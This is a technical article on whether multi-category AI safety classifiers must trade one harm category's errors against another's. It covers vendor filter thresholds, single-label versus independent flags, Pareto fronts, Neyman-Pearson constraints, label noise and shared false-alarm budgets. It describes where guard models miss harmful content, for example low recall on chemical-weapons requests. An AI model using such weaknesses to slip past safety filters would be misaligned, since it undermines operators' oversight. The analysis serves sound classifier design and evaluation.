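# Whether multi-category AI safety classifiers face unavoidable trade-offs between harm categories

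## Safety classifiers, harm categories and error targets

A safety classifier, often called a guard model, reads a prompt or response and scores or labels it for harm. It is separate from the language model that writes the response. Companies that run chatbots may use safety classifiers to screen users' prompts, the language model's responses, or both. The classifier applies a policy that divides prohibited content into harm categories, such as weapons, self-harm, fraud or hate speech. Some policies have four categories and others have dozens, and one text can belong to several categories.

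The classifier can miss harmful content or flag harmless content, and how much each mistake matters depends on the category. An operator might want to miss almost no requests for help with chemical weapons, even if that means flagging some chemistry students' harmless questions. For insults in a comic novel, it might prefer to miss some harmful content so that it rarely flags harmless jokes. The operator could express these preferences as error targets, which set an upper limit on misses, false alarms, or both for each category. The question is whether one classifier can meet all the targets together, or whether improving one category must at some point worsen another.

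### From text to action

Google's *Safety and content filters*, the guide to the filters on its Gemini language models, gives an example in which a developer instructs Gemini to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The filter scores Gemini's answer in four categories. Harassment gets a probability of 0.72, while hate speech, dangerous content and sexually explicit content each get less than 0.0001. The filter sorts each score into a band (negligible, low, medium or high) and compares the band with the threshold the developer chose for that category. Here the developer set all four thresholds to block anything rated low or higher. The harassment score counts as medium, so the filter deletes the answer and returns a code that gives safety as the reason. If the developer had set harassment to block only at high,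 the same answer would have reached the user. In another run of the same request, harassment scores 0.0003 and the answer goes through, presumably because Gemini happened to write a milder list.

Developers who use Google's Gemini API can set a separate threshold for each harm category. One of Google's examples turns off the filter for sexual content and blocks hate speech rated low or higher, harassment rated medium or higher, and dangerous content only when rated high. Google's developer guide, *Safety settings*, suggests that a maker of video game dialogue may want to allow more content rated as dangerous. The adjustable filters are off by default on Gemini 2.5 and later models. Protection against content that endangers children is always on, and developers cannot change it.

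Other vendors offer similar controls. Microsoft's Foundry platform grades text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at four severity levels: safe, low, medium and high. In the platform's older portal, Microsoft blocks medium and high severity by default in all four categories, and developers can adjust each category's threshold separately for prompts and responses. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service has a finer scale, from 0 to 7, and Microsoft notes that one text can count as both sexual and violent. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, assigns a confidence level in each of four categories and lets customers adjust the filter's strength.

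These scales do not all measure the same thing. Microsoft's levels rate how bad the consequences of showing the text would be, whereas the Gemini API blocks text based on how likely it is to be unsafe. Google illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get the higher probability, although many people would call the second more severe. None of these scales is defined by error rates, so a developer who sets harassment to "medium" cannot tell from the setting what share of harassing messages will get through. Measuring that share requires labeling a sample of real traffic, and the result can become outdated. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to its free moderation model, warns that policies built on the model's scores may need recalibration as the company upgrades the model.

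OpenAI's classifier returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each of 13 categories. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. An application might block or filter flagged text, send it to a human reviewer, or act against an account that keeps submitting flagged material.

### Three output designs

The Google example involves a classifier that outputs one score per category. Other classifiers have different forms of output, and the form determines some trade-offs before training starts.

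The most flexible design gives each category an independent score. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that returns 14 scores between 0 and 1 in a single pass over the text. By default it flags an item if any score reaches 0.5, but a team can set a different cutoff for each category. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes the same design with seven categories, where operators can change the thresholds without retraining the model. In this design, the fraud score does not enter into the calculation of the violence score. Both scores still come from one shared network, so training could couple them in other ways.

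A classifier can instead choose a single label from the list. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba's Qwen Team describes in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), rates each piece of a response as safe, controversial or unsafe, and beside that rating it computes a probability for each category with a softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the network's raw score for category $k$. The probabilities must add up to one, so raising one lowers the rest. A text that is equally a hateful attack and a violent threat can get at most 0.5 for each. When the classifier flags a response, it applies the category predicted at that point to the whole response.

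A single label is a problem because texts often fall into more than one category. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) assembled 32,460 labelled conversations and found that 35.17% of the unsafe ones violate several of their 15 categories. On that data, a single-label classifier must miss at least one true category in over a third of unsafe cases, however good the model is. The share depends on how finely the categories are divided. Mo and colleagues had merged some that often occur together, such as hate speech and discrimination, so a finer list would probably give a higher figure. Using a single label therefore forces a trade-off between categories, but replacing the softmax with independent scores easily removes it.

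The simplest classifiers give one verdict, safe or unsafe. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard trained on data organised by 46 policies, 29 of them for harmful content, but the guard outputs only the probability that the response so far is unsafe. It flags a response when that probability reaches 0.975 at one token (a word or piece of a word) or stays at 0.70 or above for two tokens in a row. The same cutoffs apply to malware and self-harm. The miss rate may differ greatly between the two. An operator can measure the difference but cannot use the cutoffs to correct one rate without changing the other.

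Some products mix these designs. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 4 writes "safe" or "unsafe" on one line and, if the text is unsafe, lists every violated category on the next, which allows for overlapping categories. The written output doesn't include a score, so an operator who wants to set a threshold has to derive one from the probabilities the model assigns to those words.

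### Counting errors

The basic error measures are all calculated from one table of counts. Ovalle and colleagues tested their classifier on 3,195 user requests. They set the cutoff at the lowest score that flagged no more than 5% of the safe requests. For this count, they treated a request as flagged if any category fired.

| | Harmful requests | Safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,162 | at most 85 |
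| Not flagged | 317 | at least 1,631 |
| Total | 1,479 | 1,716 |

The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful items that the classifier misses, here 317 out of 1,479, or 21.4%. Recall is the share it catches, 78.6%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags, here just under 5%. For a single category, FNR is the share of items in that category that the classifier misses, and FPR is the share of items outside the category that it flags as belonging to it.

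Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, here at least 1,162 out of 1,247, or 93%. It is this high partly because the base rate, the share of all traffic that is truly harmful, is 46% in this test set. If the base rate were 1% in live traffic, the same classifier, with the same FNR and a 5% FPR, would catch 79 of the 100 harmful requests in every 10,000 and flag 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Precision would fall to about 14%. FNR and FPR do not change with the base rate as long as the harmful and harmless items themselves stay similar, so they are better for setting targets.

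The threshold is the score at which the classifier starts to flag. Lowering it catches more harm but also causes more false alarms. Plotting recall against FPR at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Ovalle and colleagues report 78.6% recall at the 5% FPR limit and 88.6% at a 10% limit. In this test, relaxing the limit from 5% to 10% catches 148 more harmful requests and causes roughly 86 more false alarms. Each category therefore involves a trade-off even when it is considered alone, and meeting a per-category target requires a classifier whose ROC curve for that category passes through the region where recall is high enough and FPR is low enough.

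The curve is useful only if a model's scores are spread between 0 and 1. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose language model that Ovalle and colleagues prompted with the same policy, catches 87.3% of harmful requests at the 10% limit, nearly as many as their own classifier, but only 46.6% at the 5% limit. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, so a slightly stricter cutoff loses many correct flags. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before it answers and gives 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. Under a 1% limit on false positives, it keeps only about a tenth of its recall, so per-category thresholds are of little use on such a model.

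### What an average leaves out

The 78.6% in the table above is an average over 14 categories. At the same cutoff, Ovalle and colleagues caught 106 of 120 grooming requests (88.3%) but only 96 of 157 requests about chemical weapons (61.1%). The margin of error for samples of this size is several percentage points, far too small to explain a 27-point gap.

The arithmetic makes such gaps easy to miss. If each harmful item counts under one category, as in this test, the overall FNR is a weighted sum,

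$$\mathrm{FNR} = \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{FNR}_k ,$$

where $w_k$ is category $k$'s share of the harmful items. Chemical weapons make up about 11% of them here. Had the classifier missed every one, overall recall would still have been 72%. A category with a 1% share could fail completely and cost the total a single point at most.

An equally weighted average helps only somewhat. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, for each of its model's 13 categories. The mean is 0.79, but sexual content scores 0.950, self-harm instructions 0.673 and threatening harassment 0.637. Part of that spread may reflect base rates, since precision tends to fall for rare categories even when the classifier separates them equally well. The list is therefore weaker evidence of uneven quality than the counts from Ovalle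 and colleagues. Still, a developer who saw only the mean would not know there was a spread to investigate.

A per-category detection figure can count requests flagged under any category or only those flagged under the correct one. Of 110 requests about illegal activities, the Iris classifier flagged 84 under at least one category but only 73 under illegal activities. The first number matters if any flag leads to a block, and the second matters if each category goes to its own review team.

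### Errors that no model can remove

Some errors would remain even with a perfect model. For example, 1,000 people might send exactly the same question about the lethal dose of a common painkiller. Of these, 980 ask because of nursing, study or worry about a child, and 20 intend to hurt themselves. If the policy counts only those 20 messages as self-harm, a classifier that sees only the question cannot tell them apart from the rest. It can flag all 1,000, none, or some at random.

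The Bayes-optimal classifier is the best possible classifier under this constraint. It has unlimited capacity and training data, but only the information in the input. It flags a text when the true probability that such a text belongs to the category exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Its error rates are generally above zero, and no real classifier that reads the same input can do better.

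### The exact question

Let there be $K$ harm categories, and let $f$ be a classifier that decides, for each category, whether to flag an item. For each category $k$ the operator sets a limit $a_k$ on the false-negative rate and a limit $b_k$ on the false-positive rate. The question is whether any available $f$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{FNR}_k(f) \le a_k \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{FPR}_k(f) \le b_k \qquad \text{for every } k = 1,\dots,K .$$

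With one limit on misses and one on false alarms for each of the 14 categories, there are 28 limits. Either set of 14 is trivial to meet alone, by flagging everything to avoid misses or flagging nothing to avoid false alarms, but meeting both sets together is difficult.

A classifier's error limits can be unreachable for two reasons. First, the limits for one category may be too strict on their own. For example, even a classifier built only for chemical weapons might not be able to meet the chemical weapons limits, regardless of the other categories. Second, each category's limits may be reachable separately but not all at once. Only the second case is a trade-off between categories. The boundary of what is reachable, where no error rate can fall without another rising, is called the Pareto front. A poor result in one category is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

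Whether a trade-off is unavoidable depends on which classifiers count as "available". Calling it unavoidable therefore means nothing until one says what is held fixed, and there are at least four candidates.

One is the information in the input. A classifier given the earlier conversation might distinguish the nurse from the person in danger, and one given the response can catch harm that wasn't evident from the prompt. At the same 5% limit, Ovalle and colleagues caught 91.7% of harmful responses about chemical weapons, compared with 61.1% of harmful requests. The comparison is rough because the two test sets contain different items, but it suggests that a miss rate that seems hard to reduce for prompts may not be for responses.

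A conflict between categories may also depend on the size of the model. HaloGuard 2.0 has 0.8 billion parameters and Iris Content Guard has 28.7 billion, and a conflict caused by a small network's limited capacity may disappear in a larger one. Training data matter too. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues folded weapons into a broader category of physical harm partly because there were too few public examples to support a separate category, and they kept self-harm separate while accepting that it had little training data. If the classifier then does badly on self-harm, the cause may be a shortage of examples, which collecting more could fix.

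The last is the action the operator takes when the classifier flags a response. If a flag in any category blocks the whole response, false alarms from every category affect the same harmless users. When the operator limits the total number of wrongful blocks, allowing more in one category leaves room for fewer in the others. An operator can weaken this trade-off without changing the classifier, for example by blocking suspected weapons content but sending suspected fraud to a reviewer.

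## Which combinations of error rates are achievable

### The achievable set and its edge

A classifier with $K$ harm categories has $2K$ error rates, an FNR and an FPR for each category, which together form one point in a $2K$-dimensional space. The achievable set contains every point that some available classifier can reach. An operator's limits on these rates define a box in the same space, and some available classifier meets all the limits exactly when the box overlaps the achievable set. For most of this section, "available" covers any classifier that reads the same text, regardless of its size or how much training data it needs, so a better model would not remove any conflict that remains.

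*Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints* (Narasimhan, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2022) proves that the set of achievable error rates is convex for classifiers that sort each item into one of several classes. This means that the straight line between any two achievable points stays inside the set. The proof relies on choosing at random between two classifiers. Suppose a lenient fraud classifier has a false negative rate (FNR) of 30% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 2%, and a strict one has an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 6%. An operator who flips a fair coin to choose between them for each text gets an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 4%, and biased coins give the other points on the line. The same proof works for classifiers with several flags.

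One point dominates another if none of its error rates is higher and at least one is lower. The Pareto front consists of the achievable points that no other achievable point dominates. A classifier that is not on the front can therefore be replaced by one that lowers at least one error rate without raising any other. If random mixing is not allowed, the front can be non-convex. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) gives an example with three possible inputs and therefore eight yes/no classifiers. Only three of the Pareto-optimal classifiers lie on the boundary of the convex hull, so minimising a weighted sum of the errors cannot find the rest.

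For a single category, the front is the best possible ROC curve. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) proves that thresholds on the true probability that an item belongs to the category trace out the edge of the achievable set, with random choices for items exactly at the threshold. Intuitively, an operator who can flag only a fixed number of items should flag the most probable ones first. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the classic version of this result for statistical tests in 1933.

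### Three situations that people call a trade-off

Suppose the best possible curve for fraud includes a false negative rate (FNR) of 20% at a false positive rate (FPR) of 2%, and an FNR of 10% at an FPR of 5%. Lowering the threshold to halve the FNR raises the FPR from 2% to 5%, which is a trade-off within one category. Even a classifier that handles only fraud can't achieve an FNR of 10% at an FPR of 2%. A trade-off between categories arises only if the error limits for fraud and for threats can each be met separately, but no single classifier can meet both.

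The best-known claim that guardrails face unavoidable trade-offs concerns missed harm and false alarms. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that any attempt to reduce the amount of harmful content that gets through will necessarily make the output less useful or the system less usable, where usability covers false alarms and delay. Their guardrails make a single decision to accept or reject each text. The paper reports no error rates by harm category, so it provides no evidence on whether better detection of fraud must worsen detection of threats.

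Researchers at Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails, included the company's own in the comparison. They scored each guardrail on five datasets of attacks and five of mostly ordinary or harmless-but-alarming requests, using weighted F1, which combines precision and recall. Some results look like a trade-off between catching attacks and allowing harmless requests. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to reason step by step before judging, its score on one attack dataset rose from 0.925 to 0.983, but its score on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones fell from 0.963 to 0.821. Microsoft's Azure filter scored a perfect 1.000 on those harmless prompts and 0.010 on the attacks, as one would expect from a filter that hardly ever flags anything.

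Other results in the same tables are evidence against the word "necessarily". Enkrypt's product beat a rival from Guardrails AI on all ten datasets and was also faster. A vendor's win on its own test deserves less weight, but Gemini 2.0 Flash with a detailed prompt also matched or beat OpenAI's moderation service on all ten, though it took longer. The weaker system in each pair was not on the front for these datasets, so replacing it could reduce both kinds of error. The hypothesis is plausible for a guardrail that is already as good as the available information allows, but most guardrails in 2025 were probably not close to that.

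### Why separate flags remove the conflict

Suppose each category has its own flag and its own limits. Let $\mathcal{A}_k$ be the set of FNR and FPR pairs that some classifier can reach for category $k$ alone, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the achievable set for all categories together. Then

$$\mathcal{A} = \mathcal{A}_1 \times \mathcal{A}_2 \times \cdots \times \mathcal{A}_K .$$

The product sign means that any pair from $\mathcal{A}_1$ can go with any pair from $\mathcal{A}_2$, and so on. To see why, pick an achievable pair for every category, and for each pair take a classifier $g_k$ that reaches it. Run all $K$ of them on the same text and report all their flags:

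$$f(x) = \big(g_1(x),\, g_2(x),\, \dots,\, g_K(x)\big).$$

This bundle is itself a classifier with $K$ flags, and it has all the chosen error rates at once. Conversely, each flag of a multi-category classifier is a single-category classifier, so no joint design can achieve a combination of error rates that such a bundle cannot.

A classifier is therefore on the joint Pareto front exactly when it is on the front for every category separately. The operator can still reduce missed fraud by accepting more false alarms for fraud, but not by accepting more missed threats. A 14-category policy has 28 limits, one on misses and one on false alarms for each category. If each category's pair of limits is achievable separately, all 28 are achievable together.

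The FNR for threats depends only on which texts are threats and which texts get the threat flag. Flagging more texts as hateful changes neither, even though hate speech often contains threats. Overlap between harm categories can even help, since $g_k$ may use any feature of the text, including signs of hatred that make a threat more likely. *Consistent Classification with Generalized Metrics* (2019) shows under standard assumptions that the Bayes-optimal classifier with several outputs splits into one part per output even when the labels are correlated.

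In the opposite case, every item belongs to exactly one category, so any extra flag is a mistake. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) treat this case in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*. Their classifier may return several plausible labels for one item, and each class has its own limit on how often the true label may be missing. They prove that the best rule gives each class its own probability threshold, set so that the class just meets its limit. These thresholds minimize the rate of wrong assignments for every class at once, without a trade-off between classes.

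### What the argument takes for granted

The product argument relies on four premises, and a trade-off between categories can return when any of them fails.

Each category needs its own flag, because a classifier that must choose one label, or that gives only one verdict of safe or unsafe, cannot make $K$ independent decisions.

There must also be no joint limit on the flags, such as a shared cap on false alarms, because false alarms in one category would then reduce the number allowed in another.

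Requiring categories to perform equally can worsen one without improving another. Suppose the lowest achievable false negative rate at the permitted false positive rate is 20% for self-harm and 5% for fraud. Separate limits allow both results, but a rule that the two rates must be equal raises the fraud rate to 20% without lowering the self-harm rate.

Finally, the argument assumes unlimited capacity and data. The bundle contains $K$ complete classifiers, while the usual product is a single network of fixed size, trained on as many labelled examples as the developer could afford. The argument proves that a classifier with the desired error rates exists, but not that a particular training run will find it.

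An operator can also link categories' thresholds by accident through the score used for tuning. According to *Probabilistic Label Trees for Extreme Multi-label Classification* (2020), the best threshold can differ for each label if the score averages separate per-label results, but is the same for all labels if the score pools their error counts before computing a result. An operator who tunes to a pooled score may therefore find that easing the threshold for fraud also eases it for weapons. Tuning each category to its own limits removes that link without retraining.

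### One label for two categories

The failure of separate flags is the easiest to calculate. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 messages, 100 belong only to category A, 100 only to category B and 9,800 to neither. Thirty messages in A and 30 in B are of one type, and nothing in their text shows which category each belongs to. The classifier in this example recognises everything else perfectly.

A single-label classifier can call some share $q$ of the ambiguous texts A, and at most the remaining $1-q$ can be called B. The miss rates therefore satisfy

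$$\mathrm{FNR}_A \ge 0.30\,(1-q), \qquad \mathrm{FNR}_B \ge 0.30\,q, \qquad \mathrm{FNR}_A + \mathrm{FNR}_B \ge 0.30 .$$

Limiting each miss rate to 10% would require the two rates to sum to at most 20%, which no single-label classifier can achieve, even with more data or a larger network. A classifier can easily meet either limit alone by giving the ambiguous texts that category's label, so there is a real trade-off between the categories.

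With two flags, the classifier can mark an ambiguous text as both A and B. The table compares the options.

| Treatment of the 60 ambiguous texts | FNR for A | FNR for B | B texts flagged as A | A texts flagged as B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label, always A | 0% | 30% | 30 | 0 |
| One label, A or B at random | 15% | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Two flags, both always on | 0% | 0% | 30 | 30 |
| Two flags, each on for a random two-thirds | 10% | 10% | 20 | 20 |

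Giving each category its own flag removes the conflict but causes wrong attributions. Switching both flags on for every ambiguous text sends 30 messages from B to the team that reviews A, so only 100 of the 130 messages flagged as A belong there. To meet the 10% limit exactly, the classifier needs to flag only two-thirds of the ambiguous texts for each category, which leaves 20 wrong attributions in each. Those 20 are 0.2% of the 9,900 messages outside A. If the operator's FPR limit for A is below 0.2%, the classifier can't meet the target, but neither could one that handled only A, because the remaining trade-off is between missed messages and false positives within each category.

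If the ambiguous texts violate both policies, as a hateful threat does, the single-label bound stays the same, but raising both flags no longer causes wrong attributions, because both are correct. The data from Mo and colleagues showed that such overlaps are common.

The conflict doesn't depend on one awkward type of text. Narasimhan and colleagues give an example with three equally common classes, where each item is described only by a single number. The numbers in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −1, 0 and 1. The rule with the fewest total errors gives the middle label only to numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. Based on the areas under the curves, this rule misses 62% of the middle class but only 31% of each outer class. Moving the cutoffs to −0.8 and 0.8 brings all three miss rates to about 42%. Both rules make the best possible use of the number, yet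 the second misses less of the middle class only by missing more of the outer ones.

Allowing several labels per item also makes it possible to set the miss rates here, but stricter limits mean more labels per item. Sadinle and colleagues illustrate this with three overlapping classes in two dimensions. When the classifier may miss 20% of each class, some items get no label. At 10%, the region where items get no label shrinks, and a region where they get several appears. At 5%, every item gets at least one label, and the region with several labels is larger. For a safety classifier, the extra labels would mean more work for reviewers or more blocked messages, depending on what a flag triggers.

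Letting the classifier output a fixed number of labels, say exactly three per text, loosens the constraint but doesn't remove it. *Consistent algorithms for multi-label classification with macro-at-k metrics* (2024) finds that, with this design, the best rule still can't be worked out separately for each label. It gives a counterexample in which changing the distribution of one label changes the best decisions about the others.

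### Finding out whether single-label limits are feasible

When a system must choose one label, the operator needs a way to find out whether a list of limits is possible. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, provide one. Let $R_k(\phi)$ be the share of class $k$ that classifier $\phi$ gives some other label. For a harm category, this is the FNR. Harmless text is one more class, and its $R_k$ is the share of harmless text that the classifier flags. Tian and Feng want to solve

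$$\min_\phi \; \sum_k w_k R_k(\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_k(\phi) \le \alpha_k \;\text{ for every } k \in S ,$$

where $S$ contains the classes that have a limit and the weights $w_k$ express how much each error matters beyond the limits. An operator might cap the miss rates for weapons and self-harm and then flag as little harmless text as possible.

The classic two-class problem limits the error rate on only one class, and a classifier can always meet that limit by giving every text that class's label. With more classes, an operator will usually want several limits, and this method no longer works because labelling everything as weapons misses all the self-harm. The difficulty comes from the number of limits rather than the number of classes. Even with two classes, limits on both can be impossible to meet together, as the ambiguous texts showed.

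Tian and Feng replace each limit with a price. A multiplier $\lambda_k \ge 0$ charges the classifier for every bit by which $R_k$ exceeds $\alpha_k$ and credits it for every bit by which $R_k$ stays below. The lowest total cost at given prices is

$$G(\lambda) = \min_\phi \Big[ \sum_k w_k R_k(\phi) + \sum_{k \in S} \lambda_k \big(R_k(\phi) - \alpha_k\big) \Big].$$

When the multipliers $\lambda_k$ are fixed, this is a cost-sensitive learning problem, where errors on each class have their own weight. The classifier estimates the probability of each class given the text, multiplies it by $(w_k + \lambda_k)/\pi_k$, where $\pi_k$ is the share of all items in class $k$, and picks the label with the largest product. Raising the multiplier for weapons makes the classifier assign the weapons label to more of the doubtful texts. The function $G$ is concave, so a search for the best multipliers can't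 get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global one.

If the weights add up to one and any choice of multipliers $\lambda$ gives $G(\lambda) > 1$, no classifier meets every limit. For a classifier that did, the second sum would be zero or negative, so $G(\lambda)$ could not exceed that classifier's weighted error, which is at most 1.

The ambiguous texts provide a check. Give A and B weights of one half each and charge both the same price $\lambda$. The smallest possible sum of their miss rates is 0.30, so with two 10% limits

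$$G = (0.5 + \lambda)\times 0.30 - 0.20\,\lambda = 0.15 + 0.10\,\lambda .$$

When $\lambda = 10$, $G$ is 1.15, which proves that the limits cannot be met, and $G$ keeps growing as $\lambda$ increases. With two 15% limits, the terms in $\lambda$ cancel and $G$ stays at 0.15. Those limits can be met by choosing A or B at random for each ambiguous text.

A classifier that cannot choose labels at random may be unable to meet the limits even when $G$ never exceeds 1. If the 60 ambiguous texts are identical and the classifier must treat identical texts alike, it can only label all of them A or all of them B, so it misses 30% of one category and breaks a 15% limit. A value of $G$ above 1 always proves that the limits are impossible to meet. Concluding from a value below 1 that they can be met also requires strong duality, which means that the best value of $G$ equals the lowest weighted error that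 a permitted classifier can achieve. Tian and Feng note that strong duality can fail for deterministic classifiers when the data are not continuous, and that randomising may restore it.

In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so Tian and Feng estimate $G$ from training data. One of their algorithms uses the estimated class probabilities, and the other measures error rates on a separate half of the data. They prove that, under certain conditions, any amount by which the classifier's error rates exceed their limits shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, and the probability that the algorithms correctly report infeasible limits approaches one. With a finite sample, the error rates can still exceed their limits slightly, so an operator with a hard limit on missed weapons requests would need to give the algorithm a stricter one. Tian and Feng also extend the method to limit how often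 one particular category is mistaken for another. An operator could then tolerate weapons requests labelled as violence, which are still blocked, while strictly limiting those labelled as harmless.

### Wrong labels can imitate a conflict

Tian and Feng assume that the training labels are correct. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, drop that assumption. In one of their simulations with three classes, the aim was to miss as little of the third class as possible while missing at most 10% of the first and 15% of the second. The researchers corrupted about 7% of the training labels at random. Tian and Feng's method, which treated the corrupted labels as correct, missed 7.7% of the first class, 10% of the second and 98% of the third. With clean labels, the same method met the limits almost exactly and missed 3.5%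 of the third class.

This happens because a noisy class contains items that belong to other classes. To catch 90% of the items labelled as the first class, the classifier must put some of the mislabelled items in that class, along with genuine members of the third class that resemble those items. Label noise caused almost all of these extra errors, but an operator who saw only the outcome would conclude that protecting two categories means sacrificing another. Increasing the training set from 5,000 to 25,000 examples with the same noise did not help. In another simulation, ignoring the noise led to a miss rate of 16%, above the permitted 12%.

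Zhang and colleagues show that noisy data alone is not enough to determine the true error rates, because different combinations of true classes and labelling mistakes can produce the same observed data. To resolve this, they assume that labelling mistakes depend only on an item's true class, and that the relative likelihood of the classes follows a particular exponential formula in the item's features. Their algorithm alternates between estimating each item's true class and re-estimating the noise and the classifier. In the three-class simulation, this correction reduced the misses in the third class to 3.6%, nearly as low as with clean labels.

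Another test of the method used satellite images with six types of land cover, where the exponential formula may not hold. The miss rate limits were 20% for one type and 10% for another, and about 8% of the training labels were wrong. Ignoring the noise gave miss rates of 3.3% and 11.3%, with an overall error score of 0.691. The corrected method gave 10.3% and 9.3%, with a score of 0.268, compared with 0.233 for clean labels. The correction assumes that labeling mistakes are equally likely for every text in a class, so it may work less well on safety data, where annotators probably make most of their mistakes on borderline texts.

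## One blocking decision and a shared limit on false alarms

A chat service with 14 separate harm flags can often respond to a flag only by withholding the answer. If the operator also limits the total share of harmless items that the flags block, the categories share one limit on false alarms and are no longer independent, even though their flags are separate.

### How false alarms add up

Let $u_k$ be the share of harmless items that category $k$'s flag hits, and let $U$ be the share that at least one flag hits. Then

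$$\max_k u_k \;\le\; U \;\le\; \sum_k u_k .$$

The lower bound holds because the service blocks every harmless item marked by the flag with the most false alarms. The upper bound holds because the sum of all the flags' false alarms counts each blocked harmless item at least once. If each of 14 flags marks 0.5% of harmless items, the service blocks between 0.5% and 7% of them.

The total depends on how much the false alarms overlap. A toxicology student's question might set off the flags for chemical weapons, self-harm and violence, but the student loses only one answer. If the same harmless items set off every flag, the total stays at 0.5% and the categories don't compete. If every flag hits different items, the total is 7%. If the flags are independent, the total is 6.8%, close to that worst case, because two rare events seldom coincide.

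Each category has a smallest $u_k$ at which its flag meets the limit on misses. In the worst case, where false alarms never overlap and each category relies on its own flag, the operator can meet all the limits together exactly when these smallest values add up to no more than the budget.

### The best way to split the budget

Suppose the budget is $B$, the false alarms don't overlap, and $R_k(u_k)$ is the recall that category $k$ reaches when its flag hits a share $u_k$ of harmless items. The function $R_k$ is the category's ROC curve. The operator gives each category a weight $w_k$ for the value of an extra point of recall, and wants to solve

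$$\max_{u_1,\dots,u_K} \; \sum_k w_k R_k(u_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k u_k \le B .$$

Moving a tiny slice $\varepsilon$ of the budget from fraud to weapons gains $\varepsilon\, w_{\text{weapons}} R'_{\text{weapons}}$ and loses $\varepsilon\, w_{\text{fraud}} R'_{\text{fraud}}$, where $R'$ is the slope of the curve. If the gain is larger, the operator should move the slice. At the best split no such move helps, so every category that receives part of the budget has the same weighted slope:

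$$w_k R'_k(u_k) = \lambda .$$

The best possible ROC curves are concave (they get flatter as the false-alarm rate rises), so a split with equal weighted slopes is the best overall, not just better than nearby splits.

Seo and Lim (2025), in *Integrated Communication and Binary State Detection Under Unequal Error Constraints*, solve a problem of this form for radio signals that both carry data and detect objects such as pedestrians. Their detector has a different ROC curve for each transmitted symbol and one limit on the average false-alarm rate. The algorithm starts with no false alarms, repeatedly allows slightly more on whichever curve is steepest at its current point, and stops when the average reaches the limit. An operator could do the same with harm categories after multiplying each slope by the category's weight.

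The rule also has a form that applies to one text at a time. The slope of an ROC curve at a given threshold equals the likelihood ratio there, which is how much more common such texts are in the category than among harmless texts. Equal weighted slopes therefore mean a single cutoff on the weighted likelihood ratio. Basu, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Weighted False Discovery Rate Control in Large-Scale Multiple Testing*, credit Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg with this result, which also allows some false alarms to cost more than others. If $c_k$ is the cost of a false alarm in category $k$, the flag goes up when

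$$\frac{w_k\, f_k(x)}{c_k\, f_0(x)} > \lambda ,$$

where $f_k(x)$ is how likely text $x$ is among items in the category and $f_0(x)$ is how likely it is among harmless ones.

### An example with normal scores

Suppose each category's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 for harmless items and at a higher value for items in the category. The distance between the two centres, called the separation, measures how well the classifier distinguishes the two groups. For a category with separation $\xi$ and threshold $t$, the classifier wrongly flags a share $1-\Phi(t)$ of harmless items and correctly flags a share $\Phi(\xi - t)$ of items in the category, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose one category has a separation of 3 and the other a separation of 2, the shared limit on false alarms is 1%, and no harmless item is flagged for both categories.

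| Separations | Share of budget for each category | Recall, easier category | Recall, harder category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 1% (no sharing) | 75% | 37% |
| 3 and 2 | 0.5% | 66% | 28% |
| 3 and 2, plus a third category | 0.33% | 61% | 24% |
| 5 and 4 | 1% (no sharing) | 99.6% | 95% |
| 5 and 4 | 0.5% | 99% | 92% |

With separations of 3 and 2, splitting the false-alarm limit evenly lowers recall by about nine points in each category, and adding a third category lowers it by another four or five points in each. With separations of 5 and 4, sharing the limit lowers recall by less than half a point in the easier category and three points in the harder one. Some conflict remains as long as the curves overlap, because allowing a category more false alarms would always raise its recall a little.

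A better classifier does not remove this trade-off in principle, but a good enough one can make it irrelevant to an operator with particular targets. If the operator wants 90% recall in both categories, the weaker classifier needs a false-alarm rate of 4.3% for the easier category and 23.6% for the harder one, or 28% in total. The stronger classifier needs only 0.34% in total, which leaves two-thirds of a 1% limit unused.

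The even split isn't always the best one. Wasserman and Roeder (2006), in *Weighted Hypothesis Testing*, work out the best split for normal scores in the setting of genetics, where researchers test thousands of possible associations and want to limit the chance of any false alarm. The best threshold for a test with separation $\xi$ is

$$t = \frac{\xi}{2} + \frac{c}{\xi} ,$$

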